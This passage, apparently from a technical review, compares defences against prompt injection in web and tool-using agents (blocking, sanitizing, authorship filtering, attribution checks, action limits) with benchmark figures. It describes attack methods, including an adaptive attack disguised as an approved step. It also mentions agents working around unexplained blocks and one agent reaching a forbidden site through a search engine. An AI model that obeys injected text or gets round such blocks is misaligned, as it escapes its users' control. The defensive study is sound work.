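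Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, describe a blocking system for browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet:

1. Developers mark every tool that can return outside content. Whenever the agent uses one, the system checks the result while the agent's model plans its next step.
2. The system checks the raw content and ignores any AI-written summary of it, because an attacker's text may have influenced the summary.
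3. A classifier examines long content in chunks. If it flags one chunk, the system blocks the whole item, so longer pages have more chances of a false alarm.
4. The system replaces the blocked result with a placeholder that tells the agent what happened, so that the agent can change course and inform the user.

The placeholder leaves out the details of the attack. If it included them, the agent might fall for the attack while explaining it, or its reply might help the attacker write a better one. Zhang and colleagues also propose sending uncertain cases to a slower reasoning model.

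On 3,680 test pages, the classifier caught 84% of the attacks, and 98% of the pages it flagged were malicious. Two versions of PromptGuard-2, a much smaller detector, caught only 21% and 22%. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.905 to 0.788 when attacks were hidden in parts of a page that its training hadn't covered.

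Blocking has drawbacks beyond the lost pages. An outsider can deliberately trigger a block, and in Chrome the blocks leaked private information. Agents may also work around an unexplained block. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent may mistake it for a temporary fault and carry on as before. The blogger fatherlinux (2026), in *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, reports that agents respond to a failed fetch by trying another route but stop when a notice explains the danger.

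### A worked example

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, of which 10 contain an attack. Assume that:

- A detector flags 84% of malicious pages and 1% of harmless ones. This is close to BrowseSafe's stated setting, although its test scores imply a false-positive rate nearer 1.7%.
- A sanitizer that edits only flagged pages always removes the whole attack.
- A sanitizer that checks every page for instructions stops 90% of attacks and alters 18% of harmless pages. CommandSans had roughly this effect on attacks in AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and left 82% of texts in the SEP benchmark identical to the clean originals.

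The table shows the average result to expect from each policy.

| Policy | Harmless pages lost | Harmless pages altered | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block flagged pages | 100 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Rewrite flagged pages | 0 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Rewrite every page that contains instructions | 0 | 1,798 | 1.0 |
| Rewrite every such page, then block any page still flagged | 100 | 1,780 | 0.16 |

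The detector correctly classifies about 99% of harmless pages, but malicious pages are so rare that it still raises about twelve false alarms for every attack it catches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system that recovers well from blocks could accept a false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, the detector here would flag another 400 harmless pages and catch at most 1.6 more attacks.

Stopping the agent disrupts a task much more than skipping a page does. If each task uses ten pages, false alarms would end about 96 of the 1,000 tasks.

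The choice between blocking and rewriting flagged pages depends on how much harm a bad edit does. Let *c* be the cost of losing a harmless page, *h* the cost when an edit misleads the agent, and *p* the share of altered harmless pages on which this happens. Rewriting is cheaper when:

p × h < c

For example, if losing a page wastes a minute of the user's time and a misled agent wastes an hour, rewriting flagged pages is better than blocking them if fewer than one rewritten page in 60 misleads the agent. A sanitizer that checks every page alters 18 times as many harmless pages as the detector flags. Leaving aside the small difference in missed attacks, it would do better than blocking only if fewer than one rewritten page in about 1,080 misled the agent.

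Nobody has measured *p* for an agent sanitizer. The 18% figure may be too high for ordinary web pages, since CommandSans did little damage to AgentDojo's tasks. It may be far too low for a filter that regenerates every page, such as the Tool-Output Firewall. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recorded about half as many input tokens with the firewall as with no defence, which may mean that the rewritten outputs are much shorter than the originals.

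The table also leaves out attacks that an edit creates, because no published test shows how common they are.

### Designs in between

The last row of the table combines rewriting with blocking, much as SIC does when it halts an agent whose text still fails its checks. The figure of 0.16 missed attacks is optimistic because it was calculated as if the detector's mistakes were unrelated to the sanitizer's, and a disguised attack that gets past one may well get past the other. The user also faces the drawbacks of both methods.

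A sanitizer can leave a marker wherever it removes text, as BrowseSafe leaves a placeholder for a blocked item. The marker lets the agent detect that something is missing and ask the user about it.

The developer can also keep the original text where the agent can't read it, much as SPILLWAY keeps a record of what it removes. A user can then check a suspicious deletion, and an investigator can test whether the sanitizer caused a successful attack.

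#### Removing regions by who wrote them

A page in an online shop may contain the shop's own menus and buttons, descriptions by independent sellers, customers' reviews and advertisements. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, filter such pages mainly by who wrote each region, so the filter doesn't have to decide whether a sentence sounds malicious. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's task, but nothing from the page, and decides which kinds of author the task requires. An agent that is cancelling a subscription, for example, doesn't need reviews or advertisements.
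2. Another model labels the page from the outermost element inwards. It sees only an element and the elements around it, so it can recognise a section as "Reviews" before it reads anything a reviewer wrote. Everything inside that section then gets the same label or a less trusted one.
3. For each button, link and form field, a model decides whether the task requires it, again without seeing the rest of the page.
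4. Ordinary code removes the unneeded regions and makes the remaining outside content read-only. It also rejects any attempt by the agent to use a control that the task doesn't require.

Prismata filters the agent's copy of the page and leaves the live page unchanged. Because it removes whole regions, it doesn't join sentences from either side of a deletion. It can still hide useful content, such as a customer's warning about a seller.

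The labelling is vulnerable if an outsider's text lies on the path to a button or link and nothing before it identifies the author. Villa and Tan looked for this weakness in 90,408 pieces of outside content from 5,664 web pages. They found that 1.2% contained a control an agent could use, and about 0.1% also had no earlier sign of who wrote them. Language models did most of this sorting, so the figures are approximate.

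In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up on simulated websites, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent's task success rate rose from 4.5% to 23.0% under attack, but fell slightly without an attack, from 29.9% to 26.6%. Pop-ups are a fairly easy case, because few tasks require them. An agent asked to find the best-reviewed product has to read the reviews, and Villa and Tan accept that Prismata can't stop a fake review from influencing the agent's choice.

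#### Using the sanitized text only as a check

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read the original text and uses sanitized copies to check its actions. When the agent proposes a tool call, the system reruns the model on the same history with sanitized tool outputs. If the model still proposes roughly the same call, the system attributes the call to the user's request and allows it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the system treats the original call as the result of an injection.

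A sanitizing mistake here can make the system block a legitimate action or permit a harmful one. But it can't distort the information the agent works from, because the agent never reads the sanitized copy.

Fixed attacks never succeeded against AttriGuard in tests with four models. Utility fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. Adaptive attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences in that test. AttriGuard isn't meant for tasks in which the user hands control to outside text, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". If an attacker can edit the list, AttriGuard has no independent statement of what the user wanted.

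### Limiting what the agent can do

CaMeL leaves the text unchanged and restricts what it can influence. The model that chooses the agent's actions writes them as a program before the agent reads any outside content. The model that reads outside content only fills in values, such as an address from an email. Ordinary software checks where each value came from before a tool uses it. An injected instruction can corrupt a value but can't add a step to the program.

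But many tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. They built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such changes. Each task also depends on at least one helpful instruction that the agent finds along the way, such as a request to log in before checking out.

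In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDyn. CaMeL's developers had reported much better results on AgentDojo, which Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Together with Bhagwatkar and colleagues' figures, these results show how much CaMeL's drawbacks depend on the tasks and the model.

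| Benchmark and agent's model | Figures from | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3 | Narisetty and colleagues | 84% | 77% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 83% | 54% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Wang and colleagues | 45% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Wang and colleagues | 68% | 0% |

The comparison in the second row is only approximate, because the 54% is a published CaMeL result and the 83% was measured by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. The zeros may be partly due to the models, which are weaker than o3. But Li and colleagues also found a severe loss with GPT-4o, which they attribute to CaMeL's reliance on its initial plan.

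CaMeL also takes a lot of compute to run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent. On two groups of AgentDojo tasks, it took 2.5 times as long as their firewall.

Blocking had the same problem on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues found that two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced utility to nearly zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from attacks. A sanitizer that deletes all instructions to an AI would probably do badly too, as SIC did on command-line tasks that depended on notes in files.

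The loss isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues used an automated search to improve the software around the agent's model, including how it reads content, uses tools and checks actions. With GPT-4o-mini, the resulting system completed 28 of the 60 tasks, one more than the original agent, and reduced successful attacks from 282 to 17 in 560 cases. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and no further changes, it completed 39 tasks instead of 41 and reduced successful attacks from 180 to 5. The search used AgentDyn itself, so these results may overstate how well the system works.

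#### Checking requests to websites

Browser agents pose an extra problem for these defences because the same click can delete an email or open it, depending on where it lands. In a preliminary test in *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent that couldn't navigate directly to a forbidden site reached it through a search engine. Their system checks the requests the browser sends to websites, because a request to add a login key to an account, for example, has the same meaning however the agent triggers it.

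CELLMATE needs a list of each site's requests and what they do. Meng and colleagues expect website developers to supply it. These developers or other trusted parties also write possible rules, such as a limit on the price of an order, and a language model selects the ones that suit the user's task. Current models selected and filled in the rules correctly more than 94% of the time. The system blocked the attacks in the WASP benchmark and added 7% to 15% to response times.

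The system doesn't track whether outside text influenced a request. If the rules let the agent post comments, an injection could still affect what it posts. The system also depends on thousands of websites doing extra work, whereas Prismata works on existing sites.

#### The 2026 adaptive test

Detectors and models trained to resist injections often looked strong until attackers adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues tested whether adaptive attacks would also defeat Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls. Progent uses a language model to write rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them. The model can relax the rules after reading tool outputs, so the researchers wrote an attack that presented the harmful action as a routine, approved step.

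They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Defence and attack | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's polite disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey it. They tried only one hand-written attack, and they did not test any that used only actions Progent already allowed. Progent also cut the agent's utility by two-fifths and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this approach.

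In Wang and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, attacks succeeded in 510 of 560 cases with Progent, compared with 180 with the baseline agent. A fault in the set-up could explain such a large rise, especially since Progent reduced successful attacks with GPT-4o-mini. Even so, a defence that doesn't rewrite text isn't necessarily harmless.

#### What limits on actions leave open

Sometimes outside text has to determine what the agent does. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting request to the calendar, the sender supplies the date and place. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such an action, but people who receive many approval requests may stop reading them.

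Limits on actions also don't prevent false statements in a summary, because the agent can mislead its user without using a tool. A sanitizer could help by removing the text that would cause the false statements, if it recognised that text.

### What vendors and standards bodies recommend

Perplexity's researchers treat BrowseSafe as one of several layers of defense and suggest that other components check the agent's tool calls. Anthropic also combines methods. It trains Claude on simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Classifiers scan all outside content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and human experts look for new attacks. None of these methods changes a page's wording.

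Anthropic's account describes Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer its newest model. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of that model on coding tasks, where the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Training and detection therefore don't remove the need to limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections and also cut off live connections after tool calls, to reduce the information that could leak.

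OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security guidance, has ranked prompt injection the top risk for language-model applications for three years, according to He and colleagues. Narisetty and colleagues cite OWASP's warning that attackers can also inject instructions into a model that screens for injections.

### Which approach suits which task

Developers don't have to use the same approach for every tool or every page.

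- **Limiting actions** is the best starting point when the user has said what should happen, for example by naming the person to pay. It matters most when a mistake would be costly or irreversible. It is harder to use when the agent has to work out the steps as it goes.
- **Blocking** suits content that the agent can replace, such as one of many search results, and content whose exact wording matters, such as an invoice. It requires a detector with few false alarms on that kind of content, and a notice that tells the agent why the item is missing.
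- **Rewriting** is most useful when the agent needs an item that mixes useful and suspect text, and small losses are acceptable, as in a summary of a long discussion. A filter that can only delete is safer than one that writes new text. The developer should mark the deletions and keep the original.
- **Leaving the text alone** is often better when the work depends on instructions in files or web pages, as programming does. The developer then has to rely on the model's own resistance, checks on its actions and limited access to private data.

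Rewriting is harder to justify if the agent's model already resists nearly all injections.
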